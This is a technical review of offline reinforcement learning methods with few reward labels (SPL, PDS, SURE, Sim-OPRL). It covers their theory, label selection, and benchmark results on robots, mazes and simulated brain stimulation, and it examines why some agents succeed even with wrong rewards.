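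Some of SPL's advantage here could come from a filter that adds pessimism beyond what the theory includes. SPL discarded the unlabelled transitions with the most uncertain rewards, and in the version with fewer suboptimal labels it kept only 30 per cent of the unlabelled transitions. It also left out the penalty on the Q-function. Zhu and colleagues note that PDS uses only labelled data to estimate uncertainty, but this probably does not explain SPL's lead, because the true reward is an exact linear function of the features, so a forest can reduce the uncertainty only by overfitting.

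The next tests used three robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator: hopper, walker2d and the two-legged halfcheetah. Each robot's dataset had 10,000 labelled transitions from an expert, plus unlabelled data from policies at various stages of training. SPL had the highest return in most cases, ahead of plain prediction, lowest-reward filling and training on labelled data alone.

The team left PDS out of this comparison because its implementation used a different kind of base algorithm. They could still have run the algorithm they used for SPL with PDS's penalised rewards. Without that test, it is unclear which reward estimate is better on these robots. The labelled and unlabelled data also came from different policies, which breaks the assumption behind the bias correction. A forest's errors on expert movements may not predict its errors on a half-trained robot's movements well.

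In the stimulation problem, all methods used fitted Q-iteration. The table shows the average cumulative reward over 200 simulated datasets. All rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Method | Cumulative reward | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward for unlabelled steps (UDS) | −1205 | 0.3 |
| Labelled data only | −1198 | 0.3 |
| Labelled data only, with pessimistic rewards | −1179 | 1.7 |
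| Plain prediction | −1166 | 2.3 |
| PDS | −1142 | 0.9 |
| SPL | −1124 | 0.8 |

Pessimism on the labelled data alone improved the result by 19 points, and plain prediction on all the data improved it by 32. SPL, which combines pessimism with unlabelled data, improved it by 74. SPL beat PDS by 18 points, or 1.6 per cent, far more than chance would explain. Zhu and colleagues attribute the lead to the random stimulation and the large unlabelled dataset, which made the second penalty in PDS unnecessary. SPL also estimates the reward differently from PDS, and the experiment does not separate the effect of this difference from the effect of omitting the second penalty.

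The small standard errors reflect only the randomness of the simulation, not variation between patients, because all 200 datasets come from models of one patient. The simulator also favours SPL because it generates rewards with a random forest, the same type of model that SPL uses to predict them. Real symptoms may be harder to predict. Because the patient's device followed a fixed rule, there may also have been little data for simulating the effect of the other amplitude in a given brain state.

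It is also hard to judge what 74 points would mean for a patient. The table has no result for constant stimulation, so it does not show whether any learned policy beats leaving the device on one setting. The reward measures only slowness of movement, not side effects or battery life, which are both reasons to stimulate less.

In *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation*, Gupta, Carter and colleagues (2026) argue that most reinforcement learning methods for this problem use neural networks that need offline training and too much computation for an implant. Their simpler algorithm needs no training in advance and adjusts the frequency and amplitude during use. In a computer model of the relevant brain circuits, it suppressed abnormal beta activity better than methods based on neural networks and used less power. SPL's linear regression needs little computation, but SPL still needs a recording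 with symptom scores before it can start.

### Adding a penalty for the dynamics

Zhu and colleagues also describe a fully pessimistic variant, pessimistic pseudo-labelling (PPL), for data that do not cover every policy. It subtracts a further penalty from the reward, equal to $z$ times

$$\gamma V_{\max}\sum_{s'}\big|\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big|$$

where $P$ gives the true probability of each next state and $\hat P$ the estimated one. Since $P$ is unknown, the learner has to estimate this difference too, which is the difficulty that SPL avoids. The penalty can also be very large. If $\hat P$ puts 1 per cent of the probability on the wrong states, the sum is 0.02. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $z=1.96$, the penalty is then nearly four times the largest possible reward.

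PPL's guarantee only requires the data to cover the best policy. But the term that accounts for failed lower bounds also grows with the number of states. With 100 states and $\gamma=0.9$, it is about 450 times as large as in SPL, so $\alpha$ would have to be even smaller.

To compare the variants, the team generated unlabelled data with a policy that usually took the best action but sometimes a random one. PPL did better when random actions were rare, because the data contained little information about the effects of other actions. When most actions were random, PPL's extra penalty only distorted the rewards, so SPL did better. The simulated stimulation data belong to the second case, since the amplitude was random. Real recordings from a device that follows a fixed rule may be closer to the first, and there would then be much less reason to ignore uncertainty about the dynamics, as SPL does.

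## Choosing which transitions to label

In the brain stimulation data, a wrist sensor determined when rewards arrived. A lab with an archive of robot videos or candidate drug molecules can choose which items to score. Zhang and colleagues study how to choose a limited number of transitions to label when the learner fits a PDS reward to the labels. Their method, successor-guided uncertainty reduction (SURE), starts with 64 transitions picked at random. In each round, it refits the pessimistic reward to all the labels so far, trains a policy on the whole dataset, and uses that policy's value estimates to pick the next 64.

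### What a label can improve

Write $J$ for a policy's true return and $\tilde J$ for its return under the pessimistic reward. The suboptimality of the learned policy $\hat\pi$ then splits into three differences:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\tilde J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\tilde J(\pi^*)-\tilde J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\tilde J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The last is at most zero, because with high probability the pessimistic reward never exceeds the true one. The middle one is the loss from learning a policy with imperfect knowledge of the dynamics. The base algorithm's guarantee limits it to an amount $\Gamma_{\text{off}}$ that depends on the recorded transitions. In the first difference, the pessimistic reward is too low by at most $2\alpha\sigma(s,a)$ at each pair, where $\sigma=\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$ is the uncertainty from PDS. Adding this up along the best policy's path gives

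$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\Gamma_{\text{off}}+\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi^*}}\big[\sigma(s,a)^2\big]}$$

Labels can shrink only the second term, and only by reducing uncertainty where the best policy goes.

To make $\Gamma_{\text{off}}$ independent of the labels, the published proof assumes that the best policy under the pessimistic reward stays within the recorded data, although this is not guaranteed. The conclusion probably still holds, because the argument of Jin and colleagues also allows a direct comparison with the truly best policy, whose path does not depend on the labels.

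In the example with ten labels, the first action had nine labels and $\sigma^2=0.1$, and the second had one label and $\sigma^2=0.5$. Suppose the best policy always takes the first action. Another label for that action lowers $\sigma^2$ along the best path from 0.100 to 0.091. Another label for the second action lowers $\sigma^2$ there much more, from 0.5 to 0.33, but does not improve the bound's guarantee for the learned policy.

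Zhang and colleagues derive the exact gain from one more label, meaning the drop in average $\sigma^2$ along a given path:

$$\Delta(s,a)=\frac{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\,\Sigma\,\Lambda^{-1}\phi}{1+\sigma(s,a)^2}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the path. But the best policy's path is not known during labelling.

### Successor features

SURE estimates which transitions are likely to matter with successor features, which Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, define as

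$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big]$$

The successor features of a state and action are a forecast of the features that an agent will meet if it starts in that state, takes that action and then follows policy $\pi$, with later features counting for less. Suppose three features mark a maze's corridor, doorway and goal, and the policy moves from one to the next in single steps. With $\gamma=0.9$, the successor features of the corridor are $(1,\,0.9,\,0.81)$. The last number measures how reachable the goal is, and it is 0 for a dead end that the policy never leaves.

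Barreto and colleagues developed successor features for agents whose goals change while their surroundings stay the same. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, multiplying $\psi^\pi$ by the weights gives the policy's Q-function, so a new reward requires only new weights. Successor features are useful for labelling because they contain no rewards, which lets SURE estimate them from every recorded transition, labelled or not.

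SURE takes the transitions with the highest current Q-values as targets (64 in the larger tasks). It scores each unlabelled transition by the average of $\psi(s,a)^\top\phi(s',a')$ over the targets $(s',a')$. The score is high if the current policy, starting from that transition, tends to reach transitions like the targets. SURE sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1, which gives a distribution $\bar H$ over the unlabelled transitions.

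### Reachability times uncertainty

SURE labels the transitions with the highest values of

$$\rho(s,a)\cdot\frac{\sigma(s,a)^2}{1+\sigma(s,a)^2},\qquad \rho=0.1\,\hat d+0.9\,\bar H$$

where $\hat d$ is the distribution of the unlabelled data. The second factor is the fraction of a pair's own $\sigma^2$ that one label would remove. For the two actions in the example, it is 0.09 and 0.33.

Choosing by uncertainty alone would give the next label to the second action, whether or not a good policy ever takes it. In a large dataset, this can use the labelling budget on strange states far from any useful behaviour. Choosing by reachability alone relies on value estimates that come from the few labels collected so far, and it keeps selecting the same promising route after the rewards there are well known.

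Zhang and colleagues illustrate both failures in a maze. When the existing labels were spread evenly, the most useful new labels lay along the route to the goal. Reachability identified this route, but uncertainty was similar everywhere. When the existing labels were clustered in one area, the most useful new ones lay in unexplored areas, which uncertainty identified while reachability favored places close to the old labels.

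The product is zero for any transition with zero reachability, however uncertain it is, so SURE mixes in 10 per cent of the data distribution. In the example, the learner preferred the first action, which had a pessimistic reward of 0.36 against 0.29 for the second. If the unlabelled data are split evenly between the actions, $\rho$ without mixing is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, so SURE would never label the second again, even if it were better. With mixing, the values are 0.95 and 0.05. If new labels keep confirming the first action's reward, the second gets its next label only after 47 more for the first.

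More generally, the mixture covers the best policy at most ten times worse than the unlabelled data do, so the reward term of the bound grows by a factor of at most $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$. Choosing labels well can't make up for data that lack something the best policy needs.

The case for SURE over random labelling rests on experiments, because the theory does not show that SURE does better. Zhang and colleagues prove that the reward term shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels. Their proof covers the exact gain and a fixed distribution, not SURE's changing score, and labels drawn at random from that distribution would achieve about the same rate.

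### How many labels SURE needed

The first test used small problems that are exactly linear in eight known features, with 4,096 recorded transitions. In the 48-state version, SURE needed 12 labels to reach 95 per cent of the return achieved with every transition labelled, while uniform random sampling needed 132. In the 32-state version, SURE needed 12 labels and uniform random sampling needed 36.

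Choosing transitions by the exact gain needed the same number of labels as SURE in every case. But every count reported for this test equals four plus a power of two, so the team probably tried only those budgets. If so, uniform sampling may have needed anywhere from 69 to 132 labels, and exact gain and SURE may have needed slightly different numbers.

The other tests used learned features, so the linear theory no longer strictly applied. In the Maze2d tasks, a point moves through a maze and gets a reward only at the goal. The HalfCheetah data come from a partly trained policy. The table shows the percentage of recorded states that had to be labelled under each rule to reach 95 per cent of the full-feedback return, with IQL as the base algorithm and 50 training runs per rule. Information-directed reward learning (IDRL) selects labels that help distinguish the returns of candidate policies.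 It was designed for agents that can interact with their environment, and Zhang and colleagues adapted it to recorded data.

| Rule | Maze2d-Medium | Maze2d-Large | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURE | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| IDRL | 0.32 | 0.64 | 6.18 |
| Reachability only | 1.46 | 2.51 | 4.10 |
| Uncertainty only | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.49 |
| Uniform | 2.25 | 2.88 | 7.06 |

SURE needed the fewest labels on all three tasks, but the second-best method differed between the mazes and the robot. SURE's advantage depends on how good the policy has to be. To reach only 80 per cent of the full-feedback return on HalfCheetah, SURE needed 0.30 per cent and uniform sampling 0.36 per cent, so careful selection hardly mattered there. In Maze2d-Large, the figures at that level were 0.06 and 2.38 per cent. Most steps in a maze have no reward, so most randomly chosen labels show only that a step has none.

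The results also held with other base algorithms. The team replaced IQL with either CQL or TD3+BC throughout, including in the value estimates that guide the selection. TD3+BC adds an imitation term to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows the percentage of labels each algorithm needed to reach 90 per cent of its own full-feedback return.

| Base algorithm | Task | SURE | Uniform |
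|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | Maze2d-Medium | 0.16 | 2.00 |
| CQL | HalfCheetah | 0.55 | 2.44 |
| TD3+BC | Maze2d-Medium | 0.14 | 1.92 |
| TD3+BC | HalfCheetah | 0.52 | 2.36 |

This is reassuring, given how much the choice between CQL and IQL changed the ranking of zeros and predicted rewards. But the team compared SURE only with uniform sampling here, so it is unclear whether its lead over IDRL or uncertainty alone holds too.

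### Could people supply these labels?

A small percentage of a large dataset is still many labels. Maze2d-Large has about 4 million transitions, so the 0.15 per cent that SURE needs is roughly 6,000 labels, compared with 115,000 for uniform sampling. HalfCheetah has about 200,000 transitions, of which SURE needs 1,400 labelled and uniform sampling 14,000. If a person needed ten seconds per label, labelling Maze2d-Large would take 17 hours with SURE, or a few days' work, and 320 hours with uniform sampling.

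When labels are slow or expensive to obtain, even the smaller budget may be too large. Chaudhari and colleagues note that testing a single candidate drug takes weeks of laboratory work and thousands of dollars. At $1,000 each, 1,400 labels would cost $1.4 million.

The labels in these experiments were also easier to use than human ones because they came from the benchmarks' own reward functions, which gave exact numbers on a consistent scale. Cabi and colleagues' annotators could not supply such numbers, but each curve they drew labelled hundreds of steps at once. If a person has to watch the surrounding video to judge one selected step, selecting individual steps saves much less time than the label counts suggest. Selecting whole episodes would suit human annotators better, but SURE's score would have to account for how much the steps of an episode overlap.

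The same problem arises within a batch. SURE picks the 64 highest-scoring transitions without updating the uncertainty in between, so it may pick many that are nearly identical. Smaller batches would reduce this redundancy but require more rounds. Reaching 6,000 labels already takes about 93 rounds, each with a newly trained policy, and annotators would have to wait between rounds. On Maze2d-Large, SURE used about 20 times as much computation as uniform sampling.

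Finally, choosing which transitions to label requires that someone can still score them later. This is possible for videos and molecules, but in the brain stimulation data, a symptom score that the sensor did not record at the time cannot be recovered.

### When labels are not used to fit a reward model

Chaudhari and colleagues, including all three SURE authors, had earlier studied which states to label when there is no reward model. Their method labels selected states, sets all other rewards to zero as in UDS, and runs Q-learning. Labelling a state gives only that state's reward, with no information about similar states, so the budgets are much larger, from 10 to 90 per cent of all states in the small test problems.

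No simple selection rule worked well in every environment. In a problem with two rooms joined by a doorway, labelling half of the states uniformly at random gave an average return of 0.7 out of 1, while favouring frequently visited states gave 0.2. The recorded behaviour seldom passed through the doorway, which a policy must cross to reach the goal. In CliffWalk, where an agent must walk along a cliff without falling off, uniform sampling did worse. With half of the states labelled, it gave a return of −1,236, while favouring states that the current policy visits gave −87.

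To find out what an ideal selection looks like, the team let some methods measure the true return of every policy they trained. Trying all ways of choosing 25 out of 50 states would mean about 126 trillion policies, or more than 100,000 years at 2,000 a minute. Adding one state at a time, always the one that improves the return most, needs only 950 and came close to the best possible selection. An offline lab could do neither, since measuring returns means running the policies, but the selected states reveal which rewards are useful:

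- States on the best path came early, starting with the goal itself in some problems.
- Where actions had random outcomes, states near the best path were also selected, because they help the agent return to it.
- States with penalties, such as traps, came early even when the budget was small.

Penalties probably get priority because unlabelled rewards are filled in with zeros. Zero is too high for a state with a negative reward, so an unlabelled trap looks harmless. A pessimistic reward estimate would be low there even without a label. This is consistent with SURE's bound, which counts uncertainty only along the best policy's path.

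Chaudhari and colleagues also propose a rule that needs no measured returns. It starts with frequently visited states and gradually shifts to states one step before the state with the highest current value. It generally did well with large budgets. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, however, an adapted version needed 3.28 per cent of the labels on Maze2d-Large, slightly more than uniform sampling. Looking one step ahead helps little in a maze where the goal may be hundreds of steps away, a problem that successor features address.

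### Asking about simulated trajectories

SURE asks for numbers and can only ask about recorded transitions. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ask for preferences between trajectories that a learned model of the dynamics generates. Their method, Sim-OPRL, works as follows:

1. Train five models of the dynamics on the recorded data and five reward models on the preferences collected so far.
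2. For each reward model, find the policy that does best in simulation, with a penalty where the dynamics models disagree.
3. Simulate trajectories from these policies and pick the two whose comparison the reward models disagree about most.
4. Ask which of the two is better, add the answer to the data, and repeat.

Sim-OPRL uses optimistic reward estimates when choosing which trajectories to compare, so it includes trajectories from a policy even if only one of the reward models ranks that policy best. It uses pessimistic estimates of the dynamics to avoid comparing behaviour that the simulation cannot predict. After the last comparison, it trains the final policy with penalties for uncertainty in both the reward and the dynamics.

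This differs from SURE, whose targets come from pessimistic values. In the example with ten labels and $\alpha=0.3$, the plausible rewards range from 0.36 to 0.54 for the first action and from 0.29 to 0.71 for the second. Either action could be better, so Sim-OPRL would compare them directly, while SURE might first collect 47 more labels for the action it already prefers. Optimism makes sense for choosing what to ask because a wrong guess wastes only one question, while acting on a wrong guess can make the task fail.

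Pace and colleagues compare their method, Sim-OPRL, with OPRL, which collects preferences between pairs of recorded trajectories. OPRL chooses these pairs either at random or because the reward models disagree about them. The reward part of its suboptimality bound contains a factor for how well the recorded trajectories cover the best policy. This factor can be very large, because a preference concerns a whole trajectory and few recorded trajectories may resemble the best one from start to finish. The reward part of Sim-OPRL's bound doesn't contain this factor, because Sim-OPRL simulates the relevant trajectories. However, the published proof is incomplete, because it bounds the uncertainty about pairs not yet compared by the remaining uncertainty about pairs already compared. A full proof would probably add a factor for the complexity of the reward model.

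The table shows how many preferences each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The numbers are averages over six runs.

| Task | Recorded pairs, random | Recorded pairs, most uncertain | Sim-OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star (five states) | 32 | 30 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 |
| Four rooms | 92 | 53 | 41 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 108 | 71 | 50 |
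| Sepsis treatment | not reached | 642 | 225 |

The star problem shows most clearly why simulation helps. Every recorded trajectory passes through the same penalized state, so the penalty largely cancels out when two of them are compared, and the learner learns little about it. A simulated trajectory can avoid the state, so a single comparison can reveal the penalty. The team designed this problem as an illustration, and the gains on the other tasks were smaller.

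Preferences cannot make up for a poor model of the dynamics. If errors in the dynamics model alone reduce return by $\epsilon_T$ points and the target is to come within $\epsilon$ points of the best policy, the number of preferences needed in theory is proportional to $1/(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2$. With a target of 20 points, a dataset whose dynamics errors reduce return by 15 points needs four times as many preferences as one whose errors reduce it by 10. On HalfCheetah, Sim-OPRL needed 50 preferences with data from a random policy, 36 with data from a medium policy and 30 with a mixture of medium and expert data.

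These budgets look far more manageable for people than SURE's, but the two are hard to compare because each answer covers two whole trajectories, the target was lower, and the HalfCheetah datasets were different. The preferences also came from the simulators' true rewards rather than from people. A clinician would have to judge the course of an illness in a simulated patient. Pace and colleagues see this as an advantage where access to patient records is restricted, but the judgement is only useful if the simulated course is medically plausible.

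The evidence for choosing questions that distinguish between candidate policies is also mixed. IDRL applies this idea to numerical labels. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it came closest to SURE's performance in the mazes but was only slightly better than uniform sampling on HalfCheetah. They attribute the HalfCheetah result to the difficulty of estimating a policy's return from recorded data in a complex task. Sim-OPRL depends on similar estimates to pick its candidate policies, and its lead on HalfCheetah shrank when the budget was small. With 30 preferences on the random data, it reached a return of 49, compared with 47 for asking about the most uncertain recorded pairs.

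## Offline agents that succeed with wrong rewards

The methods so far assume that a better reward estimate leads to a better policy. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested plainly wrong rewards, training about 16,000 agents on 30 datasets. Many agents did well anyway, some better than agents trained on the true rewards. If a dataset produces good policies whatever its rewards, a high score on it is weak evidence that a method estimates rewards well.

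### Zero, random and negated rewards

The team kept the recorded states and actions and made three versions of the rewards: all zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true rewards with their signs reversed. They ran five base algorithms on each version. Two of them, ATAC and PSPI, train the policy against a value function that gives it about the lowest value the data allow. The others were CQL, IQL and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from past states and a target return.

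Half of the datasets came from D4RL, a standard collection that includes recordings of hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" recordings were collected while that policy was being trained, and "medium-expert" recordings come from a medium and an expert policy. The table shows ATAC's average scores over ten training runs, on the same scale as the earlier hopper scores. "Imitation" means copying the recorded actions without using rewards.

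| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
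| Halfcheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the medium hopper data, agents trained with any of the three wrong rewards did better than those trained with the true one. Hopper's true reward encourages the robot to stay upright and move forward, so the negated reward penalizes it for every step it stays standing. A learner that could experiment freely would soon find that falling over ends the penalties. The offline agent instead stayed up for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the recordings.

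The effect was weaker on medium-replay data and mostly absent on halfcheetah. On halfcheetah's medium-expert data, ATAC with wrong rewards did worse than imitation and scored about half what it did with the true rewards.

The clearest apparent failure, CQL's, probably came from deleted data rather than wrong rewards. On walker2d's medium data, CQL scored 81.4 with true rewards and between 1.2 and 14.5 with wrong ones, but the runs with wrong rewards also left out the transitions in which the robot falls. With the same transitions deleted and the true rewards kept, CQL scored 2.1. The deletion hardly hurt ATAC and PSPI on this dataset, so their results are easier to interpret.

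The other 15 datasets came from Meta-World, with 110 recordings per task, most of them made by adding noise to a scripted policy. In the peg insertion task, ATAC succeeded in 82 per cent of trials with true rewards and in 83 to 92 per cent with wrong ones, while imitation succeeded in 58 per cent. With wrong rewards, CQL's success rate at opening a door fell from 82 per cent to between 0 and 12 per cent.

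Li and colleagues used the true reward to tune the agents trained on wrong rewards. For each dataset and reward, they tried up to four settings, mostly for the strength of pessimism, and kept the one whose policy had the highest true score. A lab without access to true returns could not choose settings this way.

### Why staying near the data can be enough

A pessimistic algorithm gives a low value to whatever lies outside the data. The policy therefore avoids unrecorded actions, as well as recorded actions that would force it outside the data many steps later. Li and colleagues call this side effect of pessimism a survival instinct.

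Suppose the negated reward is −1 for every step the robot stands, and $\gamma=0.99$. Standing forever is then worth −100. An algorithm that valued falling at 0 would learn to fall. But if the data contain no falls and the algorithm assumes a reward of −2 for every step outside the data, it values falling at −200, and the agent keeps standing.

Whether an agent that stays upright also hops well depends on the recordings. Hopper's recordings stop when the robot falls, so the long ones mostly show competent hopping, which Li and colleagues call a length bias. An agent that stays near the data for 1,000 steps therefore has to hop competently too. Halfcheetah's recordings all last 1,000 steps, however badly the robot runs, so staying near them does not separate good running from bad. Expert recordings also help if they contain only what an expert does, because staying near them then means behaving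 like the expert.

This also explains how the agent can beat imitation. In a small grid world, the team recorded an agent that had to reach a key without touching lava. Recordings stopped early if the agent touched lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. Agents trained with pessimistic value iteration, Jin and colleagues' algorithm, reached the key with all three wrong rewards. Imitation failed because it copies the recorded action in each state, even when the recording ended soon after that action.

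### The theorem and what "doubly robust" means

Let $c(s,a)$ be 1 for a state-action pair outside the data distribution and 0 for a pair inside it. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm trained on any reward $\tilde r$ in a given class approximately solves

$$\max_\pi\;J_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le 0$$

Here $J_{\tilde r}$ is the return under the reward in the dataset, and $J_c$ is the discounted number of steps outside the data. So the agent first has to stay inside the data, and it uses the reward only to choose among the policies that do.

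The second ingredient is a condition on the data. Li and colleagues call a dataset's distribution positively biased if, for every reward in the class, all policies that nearly solve this constrained problem have a true return within about $\epsilon$ of the best. With high probability, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\epsilon+O(\iota)$$

where $\iota$ shrinks as the dataset grows and the algorithm becomes more pessimistic. The same $\iota$ limits the discounted probability that the agent leaves the data.

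They call offline learning doubly robust because the agent learns a near-optimal policy if either the rewards are correct or the data are positively biased. In both cases, the data must cover the best policy. The theorem doesn't guarantee that moderately wrong rewards and moderately biased data will together produce a good policy.

The definition of positive bias already contains much of the conclusion, because it requires that staying within the data be nearly optimal. The theorem adds that pessimism keeps the agent within the data. A lab cannot check whether positive bias holds without knowing the true returns of policies. The proofs cover ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms, but not IQL or CQL, which most experiments on learned rewards use.

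To test the claim about staying inside the data, the team deleted every unsafe transition from the data for 16 simulated safety tasks and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on nine tasks, compared with seven for the best specialised algorithm for each task, trained on both safe and unsafe data. On the four tasks that involved moving in circles, ATAC exceeded the limit roughly three- to sixfold, so deleting unsafe transitions was not always enough.

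### Which benchmarks need a learned reward?

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had found some of the same behaviour while developing OPRL, the method that asks for preferences between recorded trajectories. Before testing it, they checked which D4RL datasets needed a learned reward at all. They replaced all rewards with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained policies with advantage-weighted regression (AWR). AWR imitates each recorded action with the weight

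$$\exp\!\left(\frac{R(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the return recorded after the action, $V(s)$ is the average return from that state, and $\beta$ controls how strongly AWR favours better actions. If all rewards are zero, every weight is 1 and AWR becomes plain imitation. IQL weights actions in a similar way, so the same holds for it once its value estimates have settled at zero. This fits its score of 53.1 on the medium hopper data with zero rewards, almost the same as imitation.

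A constant positive reward contains slightly more information because it gives longer recordings higher returns. If the recordings stop when the robot fails, AWR can learn from their length alone.

Shin and colleagues then measured how much performance was lost without the true rewards. They compared AWR's score with true rewards against its scores with the two trivial rewards and the score of a random policy. The loss was the shortfall of the best of these three alternatives divided by the shortfall of the worst. In the medium-sized maze, AWR scored 134.6 with true rewards and 30.5 and 34.5 with the trivial ones, while the random policy scored 44.8, giving a loss of 86 per cent. On hopper's medium data, AWR scored 1,152 with true rewards and 1,193 with the average reward, so there was no loss. The team set a threshold of 20 per cent and kept five of 17 datasets: two mazes, a traffic-merging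 task, the random halfcheetah data and one kitchen task.

The result of this check depends on the algorithm, though. With AWR, halfcheetah's medium-expert data fell below the threshold, with a loss of 11 per cent. But in Li and colleagues' experiments on the medium-expert data, IQL scored 94.8 with true rewards and between 37.9 and 70.8 with wrong ones. AWR did badly even with true rewards: its return was 670 on the medium-expert data, compared with 4,096 on the medium data. A small loss can therefore mean either that the data make rewards unnecessary or that the algorithm fails to use them.

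Learned rewards can help on the datasets that pass. When six people answered comparison questions for the medium-sized maze, the best version of OPRL scored 122.6, close to the score with true rewards and far above the scores with trivial rewards.

Several later studies of preference learning check their datasets this way. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares true rewards with zero, random and negated ones on every dataset. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Meta-World datasets on which random and constant rewards fail. Wrong rewards often succeeded on Li and colleagues' Meta-World data, but that team had added a signal that ends an episode on success. They note that without this signal, all recordings would have the same length and the data would generally lose their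 positive bias. Datasets from the same benchmark can therefore differ in whether they test reward learning.

### When a learned reward beats the true one

These findings affect how to interpret the results of PDS, the method that subtracts an uncertainty penalty from predicted rewards. On walker2d with random labelled data and expert unlabelled data, PDS scored 101.4, while training with the true rewards scored 15.8. More accurate rewards cannot explain PDS's higher score, since no estimate is more accurate than the true reward.

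IQL, the base algorithm in that experiment, scored between 103 and 108 on walker2d's expert data with all three of Li and colleagues' wrong rewards. A score of 101.4 is therefore about what an agent would get by copying the expert transitions and ignoring their rewards. The PDS reward only had to steer IQL toward the two thirds of the data that came from an expert and away from the third that was random. Plain prediction did this almost as well, scoring 95.3.

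Filling in zeros scored 0.4 on the same data, but the random transitions kept their recorded rewards, so this is not the baseline that Li and colleagues recommend. Hu and colleagues do not report a test with zeros on every transition, which would have shown how well the agent does with no reward information.

The true rewards' poor results are harder to explain, since these rewards also favour the expert's transitions. Their scale may be the cause. *TROFI* (2025), which learns rewards from ranked trajectories, describes an experiment on halfcheetah's medium data in which the true reward was rescaled to look more like the learned one. Rescaling should not change which policy is best, but the trained policy improved, perhaps because its value function was easier to learn. Scale also affects IQL in another way. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes the gaps between Q-values ten times as large,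 and IQL then concentrates much more on the actions with the highest Q-values. A learned reward that exaggerates the gap between expert and random movements could have the same effect. Nobody has tested this on the walker2d data, so the cause is still unknown.

On the door-closing task, filling in zeros scored 0.0 and PDS scored 114.3. The recorded behaviour was the same, so the rewards must have made the difference, and survival alone cannot make every agent succeed with bad rewards. But plain prediction scored 110.8, so the task gives little support to the penalty. If the data resembled those of Yu and colleagues, 99 per cent of the unlabelled transitions were also successes, and a constant reward of 1 might have worked as well as learned rewards.

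In Yu and colleagues' version of drawer opening, almost none of the unlabelled data showed success. This makes the task look like a better test, but it also makes zero rewards nearly correct. Even so, agents scored 30.4 with zero rewards, compared with 135.6 with the true rewards and 153.8 with PDS. The results with zero rewards had a standard deviation of 60.4 over five runs, so unstable training probably accounts for part of the gap.

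The strongest evidence for the penalty is still the comparison with expert labels and random unlabelled data, where PDS clearly beat an average of ten networks without a penalty. Both agents had the same data, so a favourable dataset cannot explain the gap.

The penalty may work by leading IQL to imitate the expert. The networks' predictions differ most for movements unlike the expert's, so the penalty lowers the estimated rewards of the random transitions. Discarding the random data might have the same effect. Hu and colleagues do not report that baseline for the walking robots, but Yu and colleagues trained CQL on only 10,000 expert hopper transitions and scored 77.1. The two reported hopper scores for PDS were 42.7 and 61.5, even though it had five times as many expert transitions plus the random data. The base algorithms differ, so this comparison is only weak evidence that discarding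 the random data would work as well.

### Designing a fairer test

An experiment on pessimistic rewards should therefore include agents trained with zero, random and negated rewards on all transitions, labelled and unlabelled. It should also include an agent that imitates the whole dataset and one trained only on the labelled part. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports scores with true and with zero rewards for every offline task, which for most tasks serve as upper and lower bounds. The gap between them shows how much a learned reward could help. If an agent trained with a learned reward scores above the upper bound, researchers should rescale the true reward and train with it again before crediting the reward model.

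All versions should treat the ends of episodes alike, since CQL collapsed on walker2d when the falls were deleted. They should also be tuned the same way, ideally without measuring true returns, and tested with more than one base algorithm. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) found that filling in zeros disturbed the training of IQL and CQL more than the training of BPPO, an algorithm that improves an imitation policy in small steps.

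The choice of unlabelled data matters most. An agent can do well by copying the data if they are all expert, and perhaps by ignoring them if they are all random. An unmarked mixture of good and bad recordings of equal length forces the agent to rely on the reward. The simulated brain stimulation data come close to this, because the amplitude was random and staying near the data therefore rules out very little. SPL's lead over plain prediction on these data is hard to attribute to the survival instinct.

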